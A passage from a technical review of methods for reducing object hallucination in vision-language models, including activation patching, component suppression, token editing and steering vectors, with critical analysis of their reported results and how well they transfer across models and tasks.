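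The hallucination pathway's signs don't match its name either. On hallucinated answers, restoring its components moved four of the five models slightly towards the correct answer, although the effect was almost zero for Qwen3-VL. The logit lens similarly showed that when the models hallucinated, layers in this pathway raised the correct answer's score on average in all five. These components may therefore tend to oppose whichever answer the model gives, so the effect of suppressing them matters more than their label.

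### Suppressing each pathway

Liu and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the hallucination components by 0.25 or 0.5. They chose the factor for each model using 100 questions and reported results for 400 others. For LLaVA, they suppressed only the ten strongest components. The last column below is calculated from the reported figures, assuming that half the questions are about objects that are in the image, as in the tuning set.

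| Model | False yes answers (%) | Relative reduction (%) | Accuracy (%) | Correct yes answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4 → 4.0 | 52 | 88.2 → 87.2 | 84.8 → 78.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0 → 3.0 | 40 | 88.5 → 88.5 | 82.0 → 80.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4 → 4.4 | 76 | 84.8 → 84.6 | 88.0 → 73.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6 → 5.6 | 64 | 88.4 → 86.4 | 92.4 → 78.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5 → 9.0 | 42 | 88.0 → 87.8 | 91.5 → 84.6 |

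Hallucination fell by 40–76% and accuracy fell by at most 2 points, but the models also answered no much more often, which the accuracy figures don't show. Every model lost at least as many correct yes answers as it gained correct no answers. Llama, which had the largest reduction in hallucination, missed 26% of the objects that were present, up from 12%. The statistic d′, which is meant to measure discrimination separately from a shift towards yes or no, rose by 0.1 to 0.3 in Qwen3-VL, LLaVA and Llama and stayed at about 2.4 in both InternVL3 models.

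LLaVA's 40% reduction is a drop from 10 to 6 false answers out of 200. The 5% baseline is also unusually low. LLaVA hallucinated on 13.4% of the questions that Liu and colleagues used to find the pathways, and Neuhaus and Hein found that the same model falsely answered yes to 258 (17.2%) of POPE's 1,500 adversarial questions about absent objects. Suppressing all 30 of LLaVA's hallucination components cut false yes answers to 1.5% but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

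The figures for Qwen3-VL, Llama and InternVL3-8B may include the tuning questions as well as the held-out test questions. Llama's 18.4% can't be a share of the 200 test questions, because that would be 36.8 questions, but it is exactly 46 of the 250 test and tuning questions combined. Other results in the paper give 33 false answers on the test questions and 13 on the tuning questions, which add up to 46. The baselines for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-8B also match the combined counts.

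Random controls show that the choice of components matters. Scaling the same number of random components raised hallucination by 3 points on average across the three models tested, and by 7.2 points on Llama. These controls don't rule out that the method makes models more likely to answer "no" in general. Testing that would require comparing the method with adding a constant to every "no" score, much as Bendre and colleagues did for contrastive decoding.

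As a further control, Liu and colleagues set the grounding pathway's outputs to zero. Accuracy fell to 50–51% in all five models, and four of them answered no to every question. The researchers call the contrast between the pathways a double dissociation, but the two interventions differed in strength. When they halved the grounding outputs instead, accuracy changed by no more than 2 points. In InternVL3-14B, halving these outputs also cut false yes answers from 20% to 8%, though the test used only 50 questions about absent objects.

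### Scaling compared with a fixed direction

Liu and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucination by changing activations along a single fixed direction. One method removes part of each activation along a steering vector computed from hallucinated and correct answers. It didn't reduce hallucination on any of the three models tested. The other, inference-time intervention (ITI), trains a probe on each attention head to separate hallucinated from correct answers, then shifts the best heads along the probe's direction. It lowered hallucination by 4.1 points on average, compared with 7.4 for scaling.

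The researchers conclude that the hallucination signal has several directions, because the leading one explains only 45–69% of its variance. But scaling didn't outperform ITI in every model. On InternVL3-8B, ITI lowered hallucination by 11 points and scaling by 10. The two methods also differ in more than the number of directions, since ITI acts on selected heads, while scaling acts on whole sublayers, including feed-forward networks.

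### Transfer to relations and attributes

Liu and colleagues applied the same components and scaling factors to AMBER without further tuning. The table shows the change in false yes answers in percentage points, with the relative reduction in brackets.

| Model | Existence | Relation | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −2.2 (10%) | −16.5 (36%) | under 1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −3.0 (15%) | −2.3 (6%) | +1.5 |
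| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −10.8 (42%) | −6.5 (47%) | −9.5 (23%) |
| InternVL3-8B | −3.4 (15%) | −15.8 (39%) | −8.6 (17%) |
| InternVL3-14B | under 1 | +1.0 | −1.5 (3%) |

Performance on existence questions improved in four models. It improved substantially on relation questions in three and on attribute questions in two. Liu and colleagues suggest that existence and relation errors share much of their circuit and that attribute errors partly depend on other components.

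The correct answer to every question in this test is "no", so a model that answered "no" more often would score higher even if its perception hadn't improved. A uniform shift toward "no" can't easily explain why Qwen3-VL improved so much on relations and hardly at all on attributes. However, the components were identified using existence questions but had a far larger effect on relation questions in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-8B.

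Other patching experiments suggest that the two tasks use different routes. According to *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), visual information for relation questions passes from the image tokens through the question's text tokens to the last position, while recognition doesn't depend on the intermediate text tokens. The routes could still share some sublayers, so these results don't rule out a partly shared circuit.

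### Tracing objects that are present

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, used patching to study how models recognize objects that are in the image. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat about objects present in 500 COCO images and added noise to the image itself, before the vision encoder. They then restored attention outputs, feed-forward outputs or the residual stream at one layer and one type of token, and measured

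recovery rate = (P(yes, patched) − P(yes, noisy)) / (P(yes, clean) − P(yes, noisy))

Attention at the last position had its strongest effect in the middle layers. In LLaVA-1.5, attention from this position to the object rose sharply around layer 15 of 32. The feed-forward networks mattered first at the object's image tokens, then at the word for the object in the question, and finally at the last position. This order shows where in the sequence the information is at each stage, which a list of important sublayers would not. But since the correct answer was always yes, the experiment can't show how a model rejects an absent object.

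Their method, Intermediate Representation Injection (IRI), strengthens the components with high recovery rates. At the last position, it takes the attention outputs of the three layers with the highest rates and adds them to the outputs of up to ten later layers:

new output(l) = a_l + λ Σ_{k<l} R_k a_k

Here a_k is the output of source layer k, R_k is its recovery rate, and λ is the overall strength. The method then rescales the result to its original length and does the same for the feed-forward outputs.

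IRI raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's adversarial split from 79.0% to 85.2%. But its F1 of 84.2 matches the score LLaVA-1.5's developers reported without any intervention, so the gain may mostly reflect a weak baseline. The caption results are stronger. CHAIRs fell from 52.8 to 34.6 and CHAIRi from 15.9 to 11.5, while recall rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.2%, with captions of similar length.

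The tests of IRI's parts support the choice of middle layers more than they support the precise recovery rates. On the adversarial split, accuracy was 78.5% when the method used only the first ten layers and 80.4% when it used only the last ten. Accuracy was still 84.4% without the recovery-rate weights, and about 85% with only the attention outputs or only the feed-forward outputs.

### Noise and its alternatives

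Both studies depend on random noise, which can make a model behave in ways it never would with a real image. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with realistic text changes in GPT-2. With noise, an early attention head appeared to harm the answer, though it normally helps. When they replaced one name with another, the error disappeared. They suspect that noise disrupts early layers most, which is a particular concern for the early components that Liu and colleagues assign to the hallucination pathway.

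Realistic image pairs avoid this problem. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* patched activations between pictures such as a blue banana and a yellow one. In the LLaVA models, patching only the image tokens kept 97–101% of the effect of patching the whole sequence. In Qwen2-VL it kept only 70%, apparently because some of the visual information had already moved to the text positions.

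In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) still used artificially damaged images, for example with blur, noise or low light, but avoided the ambiguity behind the polarity flip. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly with the clean image and wrongly with the damaged one, so restoring clean activations always favoured the right answer. Restoring all the image tokens corrected 92–100% of the errors at the first layer tested and at most 2% at the last.

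The effect of restoring the image tokens fell below half at about layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL and layer 17 of 36 in InternVL3.5-8B. In the five models tested with probes and the logit lens, visual information remained readable after restoring the tokens had stopped helping. This supports the idea that the text positions take over in the middle layers, although the multiple-choice questions didn't measure object hallucination.

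The same selection could provide a clearer test of hallucination. Researchers could take an image in which a model wrongly reports a fork, find a similar image for which it correctly answers "no", and patch activations from the correct run into the wrong one. If patching a component restored "no" without also making the model deny forks that are present, it would be correcting the hallucination.

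## Editing and steering internal representations

Activation patching needs a second run that gives the right answer, so it can't correct a model in ordinary use. Other methods calculate a change to the activations and apply it directly. Some edit the image tokens to remove whatever suggested the false object, and others steer the hidden states from which the model predicts its next word.

### Projecting an object out of the image tokens

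Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, first measure how strongly the image tokens suggest an object. They apply the logit lens to every image token at every layer and take the highest probability that the object's name receives:

confidence(o) = max_{l, i} p_{l,i}(o)

where l is the layer and i the image token. In one photograph, a horse scored 96% and a dining table in LLaVA-1.5's caption scored 2%.

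To remove an object, their method, ProjectAway, runs its name through the language model as text and takes the resulting hidden state t. It then changes every image token k that has a positive dot product with t:

k′ = k − α (k · t / ‖t‖²) t

With α = 1, this projection removes exactly the part of k that points along t. Suppose the direction for "fork" is (1, 0), the direction for "spoon" is (0.6, 0.8), and a patch showing a spoon has the vector (1.2, 1.6). Its component is 2.0 along "spoon" and 1.2 along "fork", because the two directions overlap. The projection changes the vector to (0, 1.6), which reduces the "fork" component to 0 but also reduces the "spoon" component to 1.28, so some of the evidence for the real spoon is lost.

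For LLaVA-1.5, Jiang and colleagues used α = 3.5, which reverses the vector's component along the object's direction instead of just removing it. In the example, the vector becomes (−3.0, 1.6), and its component along "spoon" becomes −0.52. Whether an edit this strong damages the representations of other objects depends on how much their directions overlap with the removed object's.

Jiang and colleagues tested the edit on 5,000 COCO images, using the annotations to identify the false objects.

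| | InstructBLIP-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated objects removed, edited one at a time (%) | 83.3 | 86.0 |
| Real objects removed, edited one at a time (%) | 16.2 | 6.9 |
| Hallucinated objects removed, edited together (%) | 74.3 | 72.8 |
| Fall in total hallucinated objects, edited together (%) | 41.3 | 23.3 |

Real objects usually stayed in the caption even when the edit targeted their names, so the projection doesn't simply block a word. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hallucinated objects leave weaker traces in the image tokens and are easier to erase.

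The last two rows show, however, that although the edit usually removes the chosen object, the model often names another absent object in the rewritten caption. If LLaVA's original captions had 100 hallucinated objects, about 27 would remain after the edit and roughly 50 new ones would appear, for a total of about 77.

In practice, the method has to detect false objects itself, so it flags any object in the caption with a confidence below 0.1 for LLaVA or 0.2 for InstructBLIP. On 500 images, this lowered LLaVA's CHAIRs from 52.4 with beam search to 42.0. It also reduced the number of hallucinated objects to 444, which is 24% fewer than the 583 from beam search and 17% fewer than the 532 from greedy decoding without any edit.

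The detector works less well than the edit. Its AUROC was 68 for LLaVA, well below what token position alone achieved in Chen and colleagues' test on other COCO captions. False alarms do limited harm because the projection usually doesn't remove real objects.

### Zeroing the tokens behind an error

Che, Liu and colleagues (*EAZY*, 2025) remove whole image tokens instead of one direction. In their main example, a photograph shows a fruit stand with bananas and kiwis, but LLaVA-1.5 also reports apples and oranges. They identified the image tokens that received the most attention from the words for the absent fruit at layer 15, where words for real objects attend most accurately to those objects. Replacing 14 of these tokens with zeros removed the apples and oranges from the description, and the model now named the kiwis.

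Editing just three of the 14 tokens produced the same result. These three covered the lower part of a papaya, and the logit lens decoded them as "apple" and "orange". The mention of kiwis after the edit suggests that editing can improve recognition as well as suppress a word, at least in this image.

For a larger test, Che and colleagues collected 200 COCO images on which LLaVA consistently hallucinated, with 284 false objects among them. Zeroing the five most-attended tokens for each false object word removed 74% of the false objects, though 32% of the images still had at least one. Zeroing eight tokens per word removed about 80% of the false objects and about 10% of the real ones. The real objects that disappeared were mostly small or at the edge of the picture.

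They also tried replacing the selected tokens with the average image token, which removed 67% of the false objects, a random image token (63%) and a neighbouring token (61%). The effect therefore doesn't depend on zeros being an unusual input. But all these versions change the same positions. As with the masking test in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, a control with randomly chosen positions would show how many false objects disappear just because the caption is reworded.

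The full method first zeroes the most-attended tokens for every object in a caption and treats the objects that disappear as hallucinations. It then keeps the tokens for those objects zeroed, restores the rest, and writes a final caption. CHAIRs fell from 49.6 with greedy decoding to 38.8 on LLaVA-1.5, and from 55.8 to 26.6 on Shikra. On POPE, LLaVA's accuracy was 85.0%, barely above the 84.7% for beam search.

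Che and colleagues' evidence doesn't rule out the encoder as a source of the bias. Removing the selected patches from the image worked about as well as zeroing the tokens (CHAIRs of 39.0), and they infer from this that the bias comes from the image and not from the encoder or projector. But deleting a patch also prevents the encoder from encoding it incorrectly.

They also attribute 80% of hallucinations to visual bias, because only 20% of the false objects remained after they added heavy noise to the images. But noise hides a real plate as well as a patch that looks like a fork. If the model no longer describes the plate, it has less reason to expect a fork, so noise can also remove errors caused by a language prior.

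### What the logit lens misses

Both studies use the logit lens to interpret image tokens, but its readings are often poor. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared it with a lens that uses words in context. They ran captions from a set of about three million through each language model and stored the words' hidden states at several layers. They described each image token using the words whose stored states were most similar to it. For a patch of a clock tower, the nearest match was "clocks" in a caption about a tower.

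GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words for each image token fitted its patch or something else in the image. Across 15 models, 68% of tokens passed with LatentLens and 24% with the logit lens, which did worst in early layers. The criterion is lenient, but it was the same for both methods, and GPT-5 agreed substantially with human judges.

The logit lens can also give a misleading word, because the output matrix is trained to predict the next word. On an image patch containing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato".

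A low logit-lens score is therefore weak evidence that an object is absent. ProjectAway could flag a real fork as hallucinated if the lens can't read the fork's tokens, although taking the highest score across layers reduces that risk. The projection step is less affected because it uses the hidden state of the object's name rather than the output matrix. EAZY chooses tokens by attention, so a logit-lens error would weaken the explanation of the papaya patch but not the result of zeroing the patch.

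Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the content they decoded affects what the models write.

### Steering vectors from paired examples

A steering vector targets the general tendency to hallucinate instead of a particular object. Researchers subtract the hidden state for a hallucinated caption from the one for a faithful caption of the same image, then average the differences across images. If the difference is (2, 1) for a kitchen and (2, −1) for a street, the average is (2, 0), because the parts specific to each image cancel. Adding half of this vector then moves the hidden state by (1, 0) for any image.

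*Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI), which uses 50 examples with faithful captions. GPT rewrites each caption to include hallucinations, and VTI computes the difference between the two versions' hidden states at the last token. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main direction of the 50 differences and adds that direction at every layer of the language model.

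VTI also steers the vision encoder. Liu and colleagues found that averaging an encoder's features over several noisy copies of an image reduced hallucination, while noise alone increased it. To avoid encoding every new image many times, they calculate how averaging over randomly masked copies changes the features of the 50 example images. They then add the main direction of that change to the features of every new image.

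On POPE, VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's average F1 from 79.4 to 85.9. But LLaVA-1.5's developers reported scores that average 85.9 without steering, so much of this gain may come from a weak baseline.

VISTA, a 2025 method, and Nullu, which edits the model's weights, show how widely steering methods differ.

| Method | Where it acts | How it finds the direction | Fixed for all images? |
|---|---|---|---|
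| VTI | Vision encoder and language model activations | Masked against unmasked images; faithful against hallucinated captions | Yes |
| VISTA | Language model activations during generation | Activations with the image against activations without it | No, calculated for each image |
| Nullu | Language model weights | Features of faithful against hallucinated examples | Yes |

VISTA adds a direction that represents what the image contributes, so, like contrastive decoding, it could strengthen a visual error. Nullu removes directions by editing the model's weights, so the edited parts can no longer produce output along those directions for any image, even where that output would be useful.

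### Choosing edits word by word

A fixed steering vector changes words such as "on" and "the" as much as "fork". In *Dual-Pathway Circuits*, fixed directions also reduced hallucination less on average than scaling whole components. *Hallucination-Aware Intermediate Representation Edit in Large Vision-Language Models* (Suo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HIRE, a method that determines separately for each token whether to edit its representation and in which direction.

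A small network, the router, uses a token's first-layer vector to determine whether to intervene. If it does, a second network, the editor, splits each later attention-layer vector into a part meant to hold meaning and a part meant to hold signs of hallucination. The editor makes two versions of the second part by shifting it in opposite directions along an average difference between faithful and hallucinated states. It then converts both versions back into attention-layer vectors and uses the difference between them as the edit for that token.

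On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs fell from 51.3 to 30.2. The captions also named more of the annotated objects on AMBER (49.9%, up from 44.5%), so CHAIRs didn't fall just because the model left objects out. Editing every token gave nearly the same CHAIRs (30.4). The router saved about a quarter of the computation but didn't make the edits more effective.

It is also unclear what the editor isolates. Using only the part meant to capture hallucination gave a CHAIRs of 48.6, while using only the part meant to preserve meaning gave 37.0. The "hallucinated" training states come from running the same text with a noisy image, so they may represent poor visibility more than hallucination. Suo and colleagues trained the router to prefer edits that lowered CHAIRi on COCO images, which could also teach it to avoid words that CHAIR miscounts.

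### A vector from a single image

Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, optimize a steering vector using only one image. They train the vector to make the model more likely to write one of its own captions, used as the good example, and less likely to write another, used as the bad one. At inference, they add the vector to the hidden states of all image tokens at one layer, so it influences the text through attention.

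In a preliminary test, they compared a separate vector for each image with one vector from a random image, applied to 500 others.

| | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall of real objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.0 | 14.0 | 81.0 |
| Separate vector for each image | 47.8 | 12.7 | 80.1 |
| One vector from a random image | 51.4 ± 3.1 | 13.5 ± 1.9 | 80.1 ± 1.1 |

Shi and colleagues say the single vector consistently reduces hallucination, but the average gain of 1.6 points is half the reported spread. If that spread is a standard deviation and the results are roughly normal, about 30% of random images would produce a vector that makes CHAIRs worse.

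The full method tries to avoid bad vectors by choosing the example on which the model's repeated answers vary most in quality. It also keeps the vector close to an anchor calculated from the original image and a second image that a text-to-image model generates from the caption. The second image shows what the caption claims, so the difference between the two images should reflect the caption's errors. It will also reflect details that the caption left out or the image generator invented.

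### Separating better grounding from other effects

A lower hallucination score could mean that the model uses the image better, avoids object words in general or writes less. Researchers can separate these effects by fixing the text at "a table set with plates, a knife and a" and comparing the scores for the next token with and without the edit. They would need one image with a spoon but no fork and another with a fork. The expected changes are:

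| Effect of the edit | "fork", fork absent | "fork", fork present | "spoon", spoon present | End of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better grounding | Falls | Steady or rises | Steady or rises | Steady |
| Fewer object words | Falls | Falls | Falls | Steady or rises |
| Shorter answers | Steady | Steady | Steady | Rises |

In *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the test in the last column. They kept the text fixed and subtracted the score of the end-of-answer token from the highest score of any other token. VTI lowered this margin throughout the caption, which made the model more likely to stop. As steering got stronger, hallucination decreased and captions got shorter.

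Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their text direction was better at lowering CHAIRs, which depends on caption length, while the visual direction was better at lowering CHAIRi. But they report higher recall of real objects with VTI, so early stopping may not explain the whole improvement at the strengths they chose. Testing each direction separately on captions of equal length would show how much of the improvement doesn't come from shorter captions.

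In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Nullu didn't shorten captions, but it made the model use rare words more often. That change could lower CHAIR scores without making captions more accurate, because CHAIR only counts false objects that belong to COCO's classes. Having people check every object in the captions would reveal whether this had happened.

Steering can also damage other abilities. *Revis* (2026) reports that VTI cut CHAIRs from 14.0 to 9.0 in short captions, but lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, from 70.2 to 56.4. HIRE did better, leaving scores on two general benchmarks almost unchanged.

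A random vector of the same length as the steering vector would show whether any disturbance of the hidden states reduces hallucination. Reversing the steering vector is also useful. When Suo and colleagues reversed HIRE's edits, hallucination increased, so the direction of the change matters and not just its size. But reversal can't show that the direction represents grounding, because reversing a vector that suppresses object words would also make the model mention more objects and make more errors.

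## How well the interventions generalize

Researchers developed most of these interventions on LLaVA-1.5 and tested them on COCO photographs, using CHAIR or POPE. An intervention that works there may fail on another model, on other kinds of images, on errors other than describing absent objects, or on a measure that also counts what the model leaves out. A failure doesn't by itself refute the explanation behind the method, because the cause could be the same even if the intervention works best at a different layer or strength.

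### From LLaVA-1.5 to other models

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested one steering method, DMAS, on LLaVA-1.5 and several newer open models. They sorted questions from AMBER and the SEED benchmark into four groups by meaning. For each question, they ran the model once with the right answer attached and once with a wrong one, and recorded the difference in each attention head's output at the last token. Averaging the differences over a group gives a truthfulness vector. A second vector comes from comparing a clear photograph paired with a list of its objects to a noisy copy paired with a list of absent objects. When a user asks a question, DMAS picks the truthfulness vector of the most similar group and adds both vectors to the heads with the largest differences.

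| Model | CHAIRs | Relative reduction (%) | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 → 30.8 | 40 | 15.2 → 11.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 45.0 → 38.0 | 16 | 11.8 → 10.8 |
| Mantis | 44.6 → 34.8 | 22 | 12.7 → 9.7 |
| Idefics3 | 49.9 → 45.2 | 9 | 8.8 → 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 47.4 → 43.2 | 9 | 10.0 → 9.5 |
| InternVL3 | 28.4 → 26.4 | 7 | 7.6 → 6.9 |

Hallucination fell on every model, but on three of the four newer ones the relative reduction was less than a quarter of that on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The larger LLaVA also improved much less, so the newer models' designs can't be the only reason for the smaller reductions. On InternVL3, the drop was 10 captions in 500, which could be chance. Yin and colleagues don't report recall or caption length for these tests, so some of the gains may come from shorter captions.

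DMAS calculates new vectors for each model, so these results show that the procedure works on several models, not that the models represent truthfulness in the same direction. DMAS also chooses its vectors using only the question's text, so if every image has the same captioning prompt, as is usual with CHAIR, it uses the same vectors for all of them.

Other methods transfer less reliably. *From Suppression to Repair* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten earlier methods on three seven-billion-parameter models from 2023. All ten lowered CHAIRs on LLaVA-1.5, eight on mPLUG-Owl2, and seven on InstructBLIP. The median reduction was about 10 points on the first two models and only 2 on InstructBLIP.

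The worst failures came from ICT, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. It lowered CHAIRs slightly on LLaVA-1.5, from 51.4 to 49.8, but raised it from 56.8 to 71.6 on mPLUG-Owl2. On POPE, InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 55.5%. The reported precision and F1 imply that InstructBLIP with ICT answered yes to nearly every question about an object in the image and to almost 90% of questions about absent objects.

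Zhao and colleagues had a competing method to promote, and poorly chosen settings could explain some of these failures. Settings mattered for a method for relation errors, described below, which raised three models' scores by 2.7 to 2.8 points when tuned for each model but by 1.3 to 1.7 points when all three used the same settings.

### Moving a vector between models

A stricter test is to calculate a vector in one model and add it to another. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Their method, PTI, acts only once, after the model has stored a key and a value for every image and prompt token in each layer but before it writes its first word. PTI changes these stored vectors, which the model can then use for every word it writes.

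To find the visual direction, Zhang and colleagues use COCO's object outlines to make two versions of each example photograph, one showing only the object and the other only the background. They subtract the background's keys and values from the object's, then average over image tokens and example images. They find the text direction by comparing a caption's object words with its remaining words. PTI adds the visual vectors to every image token and the text vectors to the last prompt token.

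The researchers then exchanged the vectors of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat and tested both models on POPE's adversarial split.

| Accuracy (%) | No intervention | Own vectors | Other model's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 75.40 | 77.40 | 75.53 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 80.26 | 83.37 | 81.47 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors capture properties of objects that are partly universal. But LLaVA's gain from Qwen's vectors is about 4 answers in 3,000, and the tests used sampling, which alone can change that many answers. With LLaVA's vectors, Qwen kept about two fifths of its gain, or 36 answers. That is better evidence of transfer, but it comes from one pair of models in one direction.

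The exchange was possible only because the two models store keys and values of the same size. The researchers left out their third model, DeepSeek-VL-Chat, because its vectors have different dimensions and can't be added to the others. Even when vectors are the same size, their coordinates can mean different things. Suppose one model stores evidence for an object in the first entry of a value vector and another model stores it in the second entry. Adding (1, 0) would strengthen that evidence in the first model but change something unrelated in the other. Reordering the entries of a head's value vectors doesn't affect what a model writes if the head's output matrix is changed to match, so there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same order.

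A fairer test would first learn a mapping between the two models' activations on images both have processed. The mapping could also connect models whose activations have different dimensions. Adding random vectors of the same length would show whether Qwen's gain depended on the direction.

### From absent objects to wrong relations

A model can recognize a man, a cake and candles and still wrongly say that the man is blowing out the candles. In *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest*, Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether more attention to the image corrects such errors. They amplified LLaVA-1.5's attention to image tokens, as PAI does, and evaluated the model on POPE and on Reefknot, a benchmark of relations between objects. As they increased the amplification, F1 on POPE rose steadily, by a total of 3.11 points. The Reefknot score improved only with mild amplification and returned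 to about its starting level as the amplification increased.

Methods designed for object hallucination also transferred poorly. Visual contrastive decoding, OPERA and PAI raised the scores of three models on Reefknot's yes-or-no questions by only 0.1 to 0.7 points. But in the circuit experiments described earlier, suppressing components found with existence questions helped several models on AMBER's relation questions, so transfer depends on the intervention and the model.

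Gong and colleagues propose that relation errors come from visual inertia, meaning that attention stays on the same parts of the image when the model needs evidence from elsewhere. They compared 500 correct and 500 hallucinated descriptions of relations and found that attention moved less in the hallucinated ones. However, they measured distance by numbering the patches row by row. On LLaVA's 24 × 24 grid, moving one patch down counts as 24 times as far as moving one patch to the right, so the measure mostly captures vertical movement.

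They also tested inertia directly by mixing attention from the previous step into the current step,

new attention = normalized (p_t + λ p_{t−1})

where p_t is the current distribution over image tokens. Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowered the Reefknot score from 64.4 to 47.7. Mixing also changes how concentrated attention is, so the researchers built a control with the same entropy from current attention alone. The control lowered the score to 55.9. About half of the drop therefore comes from the change in concentration, and the rest fits the inertia explanation. This shows that forcing attention to persist can cause errors, but not how many ordinary errors have this cause.

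IVE enlarges an image token's value vector by 10% if attention to the token has just risen sharply, and shrinks it by up to 10% if the token keeps receiving high attention. It had the best Reefknot scores of the methods compared. But the threshold for a sharp rise is very high. A token that recently averaged 0.03% of attention would need more than 5% to qualify. Few tokens are likely to reach that, so IVE may work mainly by weakening tokens that already get a lot of attention.

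DMAS provides another test of transfer between types of error. When Yin and colleagues built its vectors from POPE questions instead of their usual mixture, LLaVA-1.5's MME scores for existence and counting stayed the same. The colour score fell from 173 to 153, close to the 148 without steering, and the position score fell from 133 to 123, against 113 without steering. This suggests vectors from existence questions lack much of what helps with attributes. But MME has only 60 questions per category, and as few as four answers could account for the drop in colour.

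### From photographs to satellite images

Satellite images show objects from above, often at low resolution. A model may also need to recognize the kind of image, such as greyscale or colour. In *RSHallu*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,023 questions about such images, covering objects, whole scenes and properties of the image itself.

They adapted an earlier decoding method based on the observation that the right answer sometimes leads in an intermediate layer and loses in the last one. Their version chooses late layers that give relatively more attention to the image than the last layer does, and mixes their word scores with the final scores:

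score = (1 − r) · last-layer score + r · score from the chosen layers

The table shows the percentage of answers with greedy decoding that contain no hallucination, before and after this correction. GeoChat and VHM are models for satellite images.

| Type of question | LLaVA-1.5 | GeoChat | VHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object existence | 64.5 → 68.2 | 50.3 → 55.8 | 76.0 → 78.5 |
| Object attributes | 35.7 → 35.8 | 30.6 → 30.3 | 35.5 → 35.8 |
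| Object relations | 36.8 → 40.6 | 28.8 → 25.9 | 51.4 → 53.8 |
| Image attributes | 31.3 → 20.1 | 56.3 → 61.1 | 90.3 → 91.0 |
| Scenes | 60.6 → 53.8 | 29.4 → 33.1 | 69.4 → 71.3 |
| All questions | 49.7 → 50.4 | 40.5 → 43.1 | 61.0 → 62.5 |

The correction made all three models better at judging whether objects were present, but it made LLaVA-1.5 worse at recognizing scenes and image attributes, and that model's overall score barely changed. The method also needed adjusting, with a mixing strength r that differed between the three models. Earlier work on ordinary images favoured shallower layers, but on satellite images layers 21–28 made LLaVA-1.5 and VHM worse and layers 29–31 helped.

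An automatic judge, Qwen-VL-Max, produced the scores, and its reliability varies by question type. Experts accepted 84.6% of a sample of LLaVA-1.5's answers about scenes, while the judge accepted 57.5% of the full set. The loss on scenes is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

Prompting had a larger effect. Warning LLaVA-1.5 that a question might mention absent objects or wrong attributes raised its overall score from 50.1% to 57.0%. Also having the model describe the image first raised the score to 60.9%, a total gain of 10.8 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives this gain as 21.63 percentage points, but that figure is the relative improvement. The benchmark deliberately includes many questions with false premises, so the warning could help just by making the model more likely to reject them.

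### From hallucination rates to other measures

PTI improved LLaVA-1.5's captions much more than its answers to questions. With greedy decoding, it lowered CHAIRs from 47.4 to 15.4, but raised accuracy on AMBER's questions only from 81.5% to 82.0%. F1 for the objects in the captions fell from 75.3 to 72.7. If precision is 1 − CHAIRi, these scores imply that recall of real objects fell from about 67% to 59%. The captions are more accurate partly because they leave more out, which is also true of some of the attention-head methods.

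Caption quality scores can hide this drawback. Zhao and colleagues report BLEU-1, which is mainly the share of a caption's words that also appear in human captions of the image. COCO's human captions are short, so a long description scores low even if every word is true. For example, a 90-word caption with 16 matching words scores about 18%, and cutting it to 60 words with 14 matches raises the score to 23%. A method that raises BLEU-1 may therefore still work by shortening captions.

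The paper's own method, ResOT, raised LLaVA-1.5's BLEU-1 score from 17.4 to 23.3 as CHAIRs fell from 51.4 to 29.2. GPT-4o's ratings of the descriptions rose from 5.72 to 6.77 for accuracy but fell from 6.09 to 5.81 for detail. For the other two models, the detail ratings rose slightly.

*Beyond Attention Imbalance* (Lu, Suo and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods, all using greedy decoding, and reported coverage, AMBER's measure of how many annotated objects a description names. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, PAI reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 30.5% to 24.3%, but coverage fell from 51.0% to 47.1%. The paper's own method, FLASH, reduced the share to 25.0% without changing coverage, but it only lowered CHAIRs from 48.1 to 47.5. The main results don't include caption length, which would make the comparison more complete.

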